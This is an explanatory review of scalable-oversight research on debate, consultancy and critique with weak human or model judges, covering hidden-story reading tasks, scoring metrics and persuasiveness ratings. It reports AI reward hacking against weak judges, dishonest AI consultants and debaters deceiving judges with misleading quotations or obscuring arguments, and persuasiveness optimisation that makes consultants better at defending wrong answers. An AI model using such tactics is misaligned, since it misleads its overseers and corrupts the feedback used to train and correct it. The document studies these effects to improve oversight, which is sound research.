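# Debate, consultancy and self-critique for weak judges: what the experiments found

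## The judge's problem and the protocols compared

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. They ask for supervision that stays reliable after models reach human level. In much of the experimental work, a strong model answers a question and a weak judge, either a person or a less capable model, must decide whether the answer is right. The experiments differ in the help the judge gets. Two models may argue against each other in front of the judge (debate), one model may argue alone (consultancy), or a model may write down the flaws it finds in the answer (critique). A *protocol* is the fixed set of rules for who speaks, in what order, and what the judge sees before the verdict.

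Verdicts matter because developers train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the first model is trained to get high scores from the second. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think AI feedback could become the main way to train models on tasks without an answer key, such as summarising long documents or doing open-ended research. They add that a developer would naturally use the previous generation of a model to judge the next one, so the judge would be weaker than the model it judges.

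When a judge's verdicts serve as the reward, a mistake does more harm than one wrong label, because training strengthens whatever earns reward. If the judge reliably accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model learns to produce more of that kind, which is usually called reward hacking. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that under RLHF, raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones end up training a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

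### Known answers and artificial gaps

Researchers test oversight on questions with known answers, which they withhold from the judge, so that they can count the judge's errors. The design goes back to sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then grade the result.

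Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, using answer keys from existing tests instead of experts. Their participants chatted with an assistant that often made mistakes. They answered either specialised exam questions or questions about a roughly 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. With the assistant's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small (five people and 100 questions per task), and from each group of five the team left out one person who did better unaided than the model did. The experiment showed that the design was workable, but it showed little about which kind of help is best.

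An experimenter also has to make the judge weaker than the models, and one of the two ways to do this is to withhold information. In a *hidden-text task*, the strong models can read a passage that the judge cannot, and they argue about it using short quotations that software checks against the original. Michael and colleagues did this with human debaters and science-fiction stories; Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did it with language models. The method dates from the start of debate research. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the idea, explains that its team could not yet test debaters that were more capable than the judge, so it gave them extra information instead. The judge was a small program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the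 pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them.

The other way is to hide nothing and choose a less skilled judge. In an *open-information task* the judge sees everything the debaters see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added mathematics, logic and science questions of this kind because they expect future systems to exceed people in reasoning and creativity as well as in factual knowledge. A quotation from a hidden story gives the judge a fact, which can improve its answers without improving its reasoning. When nothing is hidden, an argument can help only by leading the judge to check something it would otherwise have missed, or by supplying a step it could not have found alone.

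### One question under five protocols

Suppose one person in 100 has a certain disease. A test detects 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 9% of the people who do not. Someone tests positive. Is the chance that this person has the disease (A) about 90% or (B) about 9%?

The answer is B. Among 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive, but about 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive, so only 9 of the roughly 98 people who test positive are ill. The judge has all the figures, which makes this an open-information task. If the experimenter moved the figures into a medical report that only the strong models could read, it would become a hidden-text task.

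In *direct answering*, the judge sees the question and the two options and picks one with no help. A judge who mistakes the detection rate for the answer picks A. The judge's score under direct answering is the baseline that any protocol should beat. Hidden-text experiments can measure this score both without the text, which gives a floor, and with it, which gives a rough ceiling.

In *consultancy*, as Michael and colleagues introduced it, a coin toss decides which answer a single strong model must defend. If the coin gives it A, the consultant might tell the judge that the test detects nine patients in ten, so a positive result deserves 90% confidence. The judge may ask questions ("How many healthy people test positive?"), but the consultant can dodge them because no other model is there to answer. After a set number of rounds, or in some versions when the judge has heard enough, the judge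 picks A or B without knowing how the coin fell. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater hears from one unreliable expert and must accept or reject what it says. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens the judge's position in consultancy to that of anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. In a milder form, *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it would itself give. The choice between the two forms has a large effect on how good debate looks by comparison.

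*Debate* adds a second strong model to defend B. In Khan and colleagues' version, both debaters write at the same time, read each other's arguments, and write again, for three rounds. Each has 150 words per round where a consultant has 300, so the judge reads at most 900 words either way. The A debater makes the same case as before. The B debater replies that this case ignores the 89 healthy people with positive results, and the A debater has to explain them away. The judge reads the transcript and picks A or B. The question is set up so that one of the two answers is right, so the judge only has to compare them.

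In a *single critique*, a proposer works out its own answer, say A, instead of being assigned one. A critic reads the question and the answer and writes one assessment, for example that the proposer forgot the healthy people. The judge reads all of this and rules the answer right or wrong. If the same model writes the answer and the critique, it is a self-critique. A single critique is the shortest form of *proposer-critic debate*, and longer forms add rebuttals. The critic's instructions differ between studies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree or disagree with the proposer, while Kenton and colleagues, in their 2026 training experiments, reward it for convincing the judge that the answer is wrong.

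A proposer may reach the right answer, B, through a faulty calculation, so a critic who exposes the mistake hasn't shown that B is wrong. If the judge must rule on the final answer alone, as in those training experiments, it may have to solve the problem itself.

*Recursive critique* stacks one assessment on another. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, define the levels formally. A response R to a question Q consists of the working and an answer. Each higher level takes in everything below it and returns a rationale T and an answer A of its own:

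C1: (Q, R1, R2) → (T, A)

C2: (Q, R1, R2, and two C1 critiques) → (T, A)

In the example, one response says 90% and the other 9%. Two first-level critics each read both responses, explain which they believe, and answer the question. The second-level (C2) judge reads the question, the two responses and the two critiques, and gives the final answer. If one critic has written out the count of healthy people who test positive, the judge only has to check it. C3 adds a pair of C2 assessments and repeats the step. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that this stays true further up the chain. But the C2 judge also has four earlier opinions, so accuracy could rise simply because there are more opinions. The researchers therefore compare each level with a majority vote that takes the same amount of work, counting a C2 verdict as about five times the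 work of one response.

### The 2018 argument for debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through debate. Two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human picks the winner. Each agent is trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, an agent that practises against a copy of itself should learn that false answers lose, and the judge only has to follow the last disputed point.

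In one example from arithmetic, Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number. The judge could never count them, but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. So Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and so on, until they disagree about one number and the judge tests it. If her total is true, Bob has no winning reply. In complexity theory terms, a judge who checks one unopposed answer can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The same judge watching a perfectly played debate can handle all of PSPACE, a class that includes NP and that computer scientists believe to be far larger.

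Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and say that whether lies are harder to sustain is an empirical question in each setting. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that people might judge even the simplest disputed facts poorly, and that self-play might never reach optimal play.

The argument also concerns debaters who have trained until they can no longer improve. Most experiments instead prompt an existing model to argue. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their own work did this, and noted that the theory offers guarantees only once training on the judge's verdicts has converged. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako observed that work on debate had moved to prompting since language models arrived, and the research group Arcadia Alignment found little public work that used debate as a training reward. Prompted debates can show whether a judge tells good arguments from bad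 ones, but only the few experiments with training address whether models that train on the verdicts become more honest.

### Scoring the judge

*Judge accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the known answer. It is an adequate score when an experimenter assigns two answers, one of them right, so that guessing scores 50%. It becomes misleading when the judge rules on answers that a proposer chose, because a good proposer is usually right.

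Suppose a judge accepts all 100 answers it sees, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Its accuracy is 80%, even though its verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, is 100%. False positives are the more harmful kind of error in training because, as Elasky and colleagues put it, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

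Two other scores expose such a judge. F1 measures how well the judge handles one class of answers. For the right answers it equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts right answers accepted, FP wrong answers accepted and FN right answers rejected. The accept-everything judge gets 160/180, or 0.89. For the wrong answers, which it never identifies, it gets 0. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the two, about 0.44. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or *MCC*, also uses TN, the wrong answers rejected:

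MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and a judge who tosses a coin scores 0 on average. For a judge who always gives the same verdict, the formula gives 0/0, and Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, show why 0 is the sensible value there. The difference is clear from a second judge with the same accuracy, who accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and 4 of the 20 wrong ones.

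| Score | Accepts everything | Accepts 64 right, 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 20% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.51 |

Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because it can change with how often a judge accepts answers even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose half the answers are right and two judges rule at random, one accepting half of them and the other 90%. Both have an expected accuracy of 50% and an MCC of about 0, but the first gets a macro-F1 of about 0.50 and the second about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges more likely to agree with the proposer, which accuracy can reward. But part of any macro-F1 gap between consultancy and debate may come from how often the judge accepts answers, so it helps to check the false positive rate too.

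## Human debaters and a story the judge cannot read

Before language models could argue well, a group at New York University tested debate with people in every role. The questions came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test that members of the group had built for language models. For the test, 22 hired writers read passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Three-quarters of the passages are stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction. One group of readers then answered each question with no time limit, and another had 45 seconds, enough to skim or to search for a keyword. Questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong and the unhurried ones got right went into a hard subset, which holds 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. New readers without a time limit, voting in groups of three, matched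 the answer key on 93.5% of a sample of questions and on 89.1% of the hard ones.

Obscure fiction suits an experiment on debate because the judge is unlikely to know the story, and a debater can rarely settle a hard question with one sentence from it. Software checks the quotations, so a dishonest debater cannot invent any, but can still choose misleading ones, leave out the surrounding lines and make false claims in the rest of the argument.

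### Two null results

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 experienced freelance writers to read the passages and argue for one of two answers, either the right one or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

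The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question. The whole passage was on the screen during that time, so this was not a true hidden-text task. The workers rotated between three conditions: the passage alone, the passage with both sides' quotations, and the passage with quotations and arguments.

Quotations helped judges, but adding arguments brought no measurable further improvement. On about half of the questions, those whose wrong option had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. On the other questions, too, they did slightly worse with quotations and arguments than with quotations alone. The opposing writers had picked the quotations, so this part of a debate was useful.

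Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the wrong side's case. Mistrust may also have played a part. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, nearly a quarter had stopped reading the arguments or never used them, some because a false argument had misled them. Lack of time is a less likely cause, because time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference in pilot rounds.

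A follow-up tested whether adding rebuttals would help. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. To get better judges, they tried out 32 freelancers and kept the best 16. These judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals, with up to five minutes and the full passage each time. For comparison, they judged other questions with quotations but no arguments. They could also abstain, and the bonuses made abstaining the better choice for anyone less than 60% sure.

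Judges who saw only quotations were right 74.8% of the time on both verdicts. Judges who also saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. When the team changed the bonuses so that judges should abstain unless they were 75% sure, judges were wrong on 13.7% of questions without arguments and 13.3% with them. Arguments made no statistically significant difference under either bonus scheme.

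Poor writing does not explain this. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, which averaged more than 7 out of 10, and found that at least 85% of the rebuttals addressed the argument they were meant to attack. They attributed the result partly to the questions. When a question asks about a story's mood, for example, both answers may be defensible and one only somewhat better. They concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension, though it might still help with highly technical tasks.

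### The 2023 debates

Michael and colleagues, from the same group, no longer let the judge read the story. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, were 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. The questions were about Gutenberg stories, and the researchers used only hard ones that needed more than a sentence or two of context. Nobody judged two questions about the same story. Judges were nearly undecided at the start of 91% of debates, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

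After the judge states these starting probabilities, each debater writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge then comments or asks questions, debater A replies, debater B replies, and this repeats until the judge ends the debate. The judge sees both speeches of a round together, because a dishonest debater often takes longer to write and the delay could reveal who is lying. A speech can have at most 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, so a round reveals at most about 1.8% of an average story. A consultant gets twice the space, and the judge again decides when to stop.

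At the end the judge earns a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gives to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at once scores −1. One who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores below −6, so bluffing is expensive. The length penalty is mild: a well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure gains from another round if it raises that figure to 92%. Debaters earn the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to their side, with no length penalty. The scores decided places on a leaderboard and had no effect on pay.

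The team collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was the debater or consultant in some of them, but the judges were always human.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
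| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). If the protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4 times in 100. The p-value stayed below the usual threshold of 0.05 when the team allowed for differences between individual judges. The percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in the debates and 25 in the consultancies. One more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised the p-value to about 0.06.

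Michael and colleagues also describe the debates as 68% as long as the consultancies. That figure matches the ratio of rounds. Debaters wrote more per round than consultants did (1,319 characters against 1,004), so the debates had only about a tenth less text, but they contained 61% as much quotation from the story.

Judges of human consultancies were right three-quarters of the time, but without the length penalty their scores would have averaged roughly −1, the score for saying 50% and stopping. Compared with that baseline, their confident mistakes lost about as many points as their correct verdicts gained. Judges of human debates were better calibrated, but they too were overconfident: when they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

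The advantage of debate disappeared with GPT-4, mainly, it seems, because GPT-4 argued badly. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted was repetition, against 3% for human debaters, and judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the other side's arguments, against 2.5 for people. It was also worse at lying. As a dishonest consultant it deceived the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for people. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer (74%) than when it defended the wrong one, perhaps because they could catch its clumsy lies but could never be sure it was honest.

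When human experts replace GPT-4 as the arguers, judge accuracy rises from 78% to 84% in debate and falls from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that more skilled arguers make debate work better and consultancy work worse. That would be an important advantage for debate, because models will keep getting better at arguing. But neither change is statistically significant, and GPT-4 differs from the experts in more than skill, since OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and honest. A better test needs many debaters at different skill levels, which Khan and colleagues later got by using language models on the same kind of task.

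### Why judges erred

Michael and colleagues published transcripts of the same question under each protocol, picked because they illustrate the difference well. In the story "The Cool War", a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells arms to two Cubans. The judge had to decide whether he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, which is the right answer, or wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans.

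In the human debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge gave that side a 70% chance of being right. The honest debater then quoted later lines in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car, and another character reports that it has turned up. The judge noticed that the dishonest debater had not contested any of this and ended the debate after three rounds, 99% sure of the right answer.

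In the human consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the same remark about disturbances. The judge asked what an opponent would say, then asked for the opening and closing lines of the story, and kept pressing for evidence of Pashkov's motives. The consultant cooperated cheerfully for eleven turns without mentioning the planted invoice. The judge gave up, assigning a 60% probability to the wrong answer.

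The team read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged each with one or more causes. In 52% of the failed consultancies, as in this one, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater did not make good use of the evidence in the story. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the reasoning behind the verdict.

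Michael and colleagues argue that mistakes in debate are easier to fix than those in consultancy. Judges can learn to wait one more round, and better debaters will miss less evidence, whereas a better consultant will hide evidence more effectively. The argument is plausible, but it rests on about 25 failures per protocol, which the researchers classified themselves. They acknowledge that better training would also improve the dishonest debaters, and that there may be strong dishonest strategies their debaters never discovered. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found one such strategy in 2020 in debates about physics problems, a long argument in which neither side can say which step is wrong. It was not a significant problem in the story debates, but those differed from the physics debates in many ways. For example, debaters could back up their claims with quotations.

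### From no effect to a ten-point gap

Almost everything about the design changed between 2022 and 2023.

| | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Open-ended (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Whole text, 90 seconds | Whole text, up to 5 minutes per verdict | Quotations only |
| Rebuttals | None | One per side | Until the judge stops |
| Judge may ask questions | No | No | Yes |
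| Arguers | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 freelancers chosen from 32 | The debaters themselves, with months of practice |
| Comparison | Same task without arguments | Same task without arguments | Consultancy |

The results do not contradict each other because the experiments made different comparisons. In 2022, judges without arguments had access to the story and were right roughly 70% to 75% of the time. In 2023, judges without arguments could only have guessed, so the team compared debate with consultancy instead. None of these experiments tested whether debate works better than consultancy when the judge has access to the story, or whether arguments work better than quotations alone when the judge does not.

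Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for the change. The debate could always go on for another round, so a debater who lied risked being caught. Judges could ask about whatever confused them. They also could not skim the story, so they had to rely on the debaters, whereas the 2022 judges may have learned more from skimming than from the arguments.

The number of rounds is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 2022, adding a rebuttal did not make judges more or less accurate, and the 2023 debates were not much longer, averaging 2.7 rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used trained language models, also found judges equally accurate after one turn and after two. But the 2022 and 2024 experiments fixed the number of turns in advance, so they cannot show whether the threat of another round kept the 2023 debaters more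 honest.

The two-turn study also chose better judges and still found no benefit from debate, so selection alone was not enough. However, that study did not give its judges months of practice or train them as debaters. The only direct evidence about the effect of the judge's questions comes from informal pilots. When judges could not intervene, debates often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how clear their case was, and judges were left with basic confusions. The team gives no accuracy figures for these pilots.

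Quotations are the only ingredient that an experiment tested separately, and they helped. But every design included them, so their presence cannot explain the change. They probably matter more to a judge who has nothing else to read.

The GPT-4 sessions had the hidden story, the judge's questions and the open-ended format, but debate did no better than consultancy. So those features do not guarantee debate an advantage when the debaters are weak, although with about 80 sessions per protocol a modest advantage could have gone unnoticed. Hiding the story is probably the largest single change, because it removes the judge's other source of information. But the team made that change together with all the others, so nobody can say how much of the result is due to it.

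### Objections and replies

When habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]* shared the work on the AI Alignment Forum, readers challenged it and two of its authors answered. One reader considered the result effectively negative because the effect was small, only one comparison was significant, and the team had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Julian Michael replied that human debate against human consultancy was the comparison where the team had expected a clear difference from the start. Each debate took about two hours of people's time, which kept the sample small. The experts' advantage was also small, since they only knew a story that takes half an hour to read, and Michael expected debate to help more as that advantage grows.

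The reply addresses the suspicion that the team picked its best comparison afterwards, but the result is just as fragile. A year later, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) still presented the result as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough, but cautioned that it came from a single domain.

Some of the judges were unusually careful. The two most accurate, both authors of the paper, made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged. In the remaining debates, the other judges were right about 80% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with the 74% for consultancy, which includes the two authors' verdicts, but it suggests that ordinary judges would gain less from debate than the headline figure implies. The authors, who had designed the protocol and knew its pitfalls, instead think their own record shows what careful judging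 can achieve. They think more careful judges could bring debate to 90% or more, while many of the errors in consultancy would remain because the consultant had outmanoeuvred the judge.

Another worry is that consultancy was too weak a baseline for debate, but Habryka was puzzled that judges did so well in it. A dishonest consultant who refused to answer any questions should leave the judge guessing and so win half the time, yet the real ones won only 40% of the time. Michael explained that the judge knows which answer the consultant is defending, so refusing to argue for it would reveal that it was wrong. A dishonest consultant therefore has to argue, and a persistent judge can sometimes win. In a consultancy about a story called "Muck Man", the consultant claimed that the main benefit of having one's body altered for life on another planet was superhuman powers. The judge kept asking, by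 line number, for the text missing between the quotations. After nine turns, the judge had learned that hardly anyone wanted the alteration and that convicts accepted it to shorten their sentences, and chose the right answer with 90% confidence. The authors call this outcome atypical, but they consider consultancy a reasonably strong baseline when the judge is a skilled questioner. There is a separate dispute about whether a consultant should have to defend the wrong answer half the time.

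The timing of the experiments is a better reason to doubt the baseline. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but devised consultancy only in June. By the time the team held regular sessions to review mistakes, participants were experienced at judging debates but still learning how to question a consultant. The statistical check for differences between judges adjusts for each judge's skill but not for their practice with each protocol. Some of the ten points may therefore reflect familiarity with debate, and the published figures do not show how many.

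## Language-model debaters and the same hidden stories

Khan and colleagues kept the hidden stories but used language models as debaters, which made it practical to run thousands of debates between models of different strengths. Both models and people served as judges. The team ran the experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, mainly with GPT-4-Turbo, the most capable model available to them.

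### How the debates worked

The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY. The team kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and found unambiguous, and that fewer than half of the hurried readers had got right. From each question's four options, the team used the right answer and the wrong one that readers had rated most tempting. A model that has to defend an absurd answer tends to concede, so the wrong answer needs to be tempting.

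The debaters have the whole story, typically about 7,000 tokens. Before each speech, a debater writes notes that no other participant sees. Debaters are instructed to give the judge the necessary background in round one, attack the opponent's case in round two and answer the opponent's criticisms in round three. Software checks each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitals, and labels it verified or unverified. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations, but model judges ignored the labels at first. When the team relabelled one side's quotations as unverified on 150 questions, it made no difference to accuracy until they rewrote the judge's prompt.

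In *interactive debate*, the judge can also comment or ask questions after each round. A consultant also makes three speeches and answers questions between them. The two baselines are the judge's accuracy with and without the story.

For the human trial, a recruitment company supplied 30 paid judges. After training them on easier questions, Khan and colleagues kept 21, dropping those who agreed least with the other judges or wrote poor explanations. They did not select for accuracy because an overseer without an answer key could not do so. The main test had 47 questions, each about a different story, and produced 953 verdicts. Each judge took part in live sessions for some questions and only read finished transcripts for others. In the finished consultancy transcripts, GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant.

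### Accuracy under each protocol

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Debate beat consultancy for model judges, both on the questions used to test people and on a larger set of 400. Debate also beat consultancy for human judges, and the gap was statistically significant with finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and, narrowly, with live sessions (p = 0.048). Michael and colleagues found the same ten-point gap with human debaters but not with GPT-4. The human score without any help is less comparable because it comes from a separate trial with 24 other questions and 480 verdicts.

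Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions during a debate, and model judges did slightly worse when they could. Judges' questions may have mattered more in the pilots by Michael and colleagues because those debates could end too early, whereas here every debate ran for three rounds.

The human judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. When the researchers kept only verdicts from finished debates in which the judge was at least 75% sure, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them. Combining up to six judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%. The human judges tended to be underconfident, whereas GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. It sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places and was more than 98% sure both times, so the researchers had it judge every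 debate in both orders.

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the published code on 40 questions for about $60. GPT-4-Turbo answered 16 questions correctly with no help, 33 after a debate and 34 after reading the story. In consultancy it was right in 52 of 80 sessions, or 65% (Fleming reports 57.5% because of an addition error). The sample is tiny, but the debaters weren't optimised for persuasiveness, so debate can beat guessing without such optimisation.

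### Measuring and raising persuasiveness

A debater's *win rate* is how often the judge picks its answer, and an experimenter can compute it without knowing which answers are right. Some answers are easier to defend, so the two debaters swap sides and the researchers average the results from both sides. If a debater wins 70% of debates with one set of answers and 50% with the other, its win rate is 60%.

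Win rates against different opponents are hard to compare, so Khan and colleagues converted them into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If debaters X and Y have ratings E(X) and E(Y), the formula for the chance that X wins is

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E(Y) − E(X)) / 400))

Debaters with equal ratings would each win 50% of the time, and the 60% win rate above corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. With a plain Claude 2.1 set at zero, the strongest version of GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and the strongest version of the older GPT-3.5-Turbo had −60. This 201-point gap implies that GPT-4-Turbo would win 76% of debates between them.

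These ratings came from a tournament of 20 debaters on 291 questions. The team made the debaters from four models, mainly through *best-of-N*, in which the debater writes N versions of its next speech. A second model, which cannot see the story, reads each version beside a one-line stand-in for the opponent's reply and estimates how likely it would be to choose the debater's answer. The version with the highest estimate goes into the debate. A larger N therefore puts more persuasive pressure on the judge without changing the underlying model. When GPT-4-Turbo judged, GPT-3.5-Turbo with N = 16 beat the same model without best-of-N 77% of the time. As a debater, GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving at about N = 16.

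In the other method, *critique-and-refine*, a critic with access to the story writes several criticisms of a draft speech, another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises the draft. This also made debaters more persuasive, but less than best-of-N did. The team suggests that writing a useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument.

### What stronger arguers did to accuracy

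A more persuasive debater could make judges more or less accurate, because it may become better at defending both right and wrong answers. Khan and colleagues therefore gave each debater two more ratings, one for arguing the right answer and one for arguing the wrong one. Debaters did better when arguing the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters.

The advantage determines what happens when a model debates a copy of itself. If its rating is A points higher on the right side than on the wrong side, the same formula gives

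judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A / 400))

A rating advantage of 100 points gives 64% accuracy, and one of 200 points gives 76%. If both ratings rise by the same amount, accuracy does not change. The team checked the trend by having debaters from the tournament argue against copies of themselves on a separate set of 400 questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The trend also held with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments.

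In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell when arguments were selected for persuasiveness, and selection helped consultants most when they were wrong. The researchers argue that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers but poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve their deception.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 90% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 40% when arguing for the wrong one. The judge's accuracy is the average of 90% and 60%, or 75%. If the consultant's success rates rise to 95% and 65%, accuracy drops to 65%. If the consultant always convinces the judge, accuracy is 50%. In a debate, a gain for one side is a loss for the other, so greater persuasiveness does not force accuracy down in this way.

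These trends matter more than the 76% and 54% figures, which describe particular models that newer ones soon replaced. The trends also matter because training on a judge's verdicts rewards models for persuading the judge. As models become more persuasive, this training makes the verdicts more reliable if the judge's accuracy rises, but if accuracy falls, a protocol that looks adequate at the start will get worse during training.

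There is less evidence that the same trend holds for human judges. The team had people judge debates by two weaker debaters, one based on Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and one on GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60), and collected 519 verdicts on 32 questions. Accuracy was lower than in any of the trials with GPT-4 models, where it ranged from 86% to 92%. But ratings based on model judges are evidently only a rough guide to what persuades people. The two weaker debaters produced very similar results despite being 139 points apart, yet accuracy was lower with the Claude debater than with the GPT-4-Turbo one, which was rated only 62 points higher.

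### Evidence or refutation

Irving and colleagues had assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. With a hidden story, a debater can refute an opponent's false claim about a character simply by quoting the line that contradicts it. The judge cannot read the story but knows the line is in it because quotations are verified. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this verification, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

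One experiment tested the importance of quotations by running debate and consultancy in three forms, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. Judges did worst when they saw arguments without quotations, better when they saw both, and best when they saw quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. This fits the 2022 result of Parrish and colleagues, whose human judges benefited from quotations but not measurably from the arguments around them.

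The team's reading of all 161 wrong human verdicts also suggests that the choice of evidence matters. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater chose its quotations poorly, and in 26% it did not respond adequately to its opponent. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The second debater seems to help mostly by supplying passages that the first would leave out. Rebuttal may matter less, since model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds.

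If a debate mainly passes on evidence, the judge should do better still with all of the evidence, and it did. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it read the story. The team expresses debate's contribution as the share of the gap between the two baselines that it closes:

share of gap closed = (protocol − no help) / (whole story − no help)

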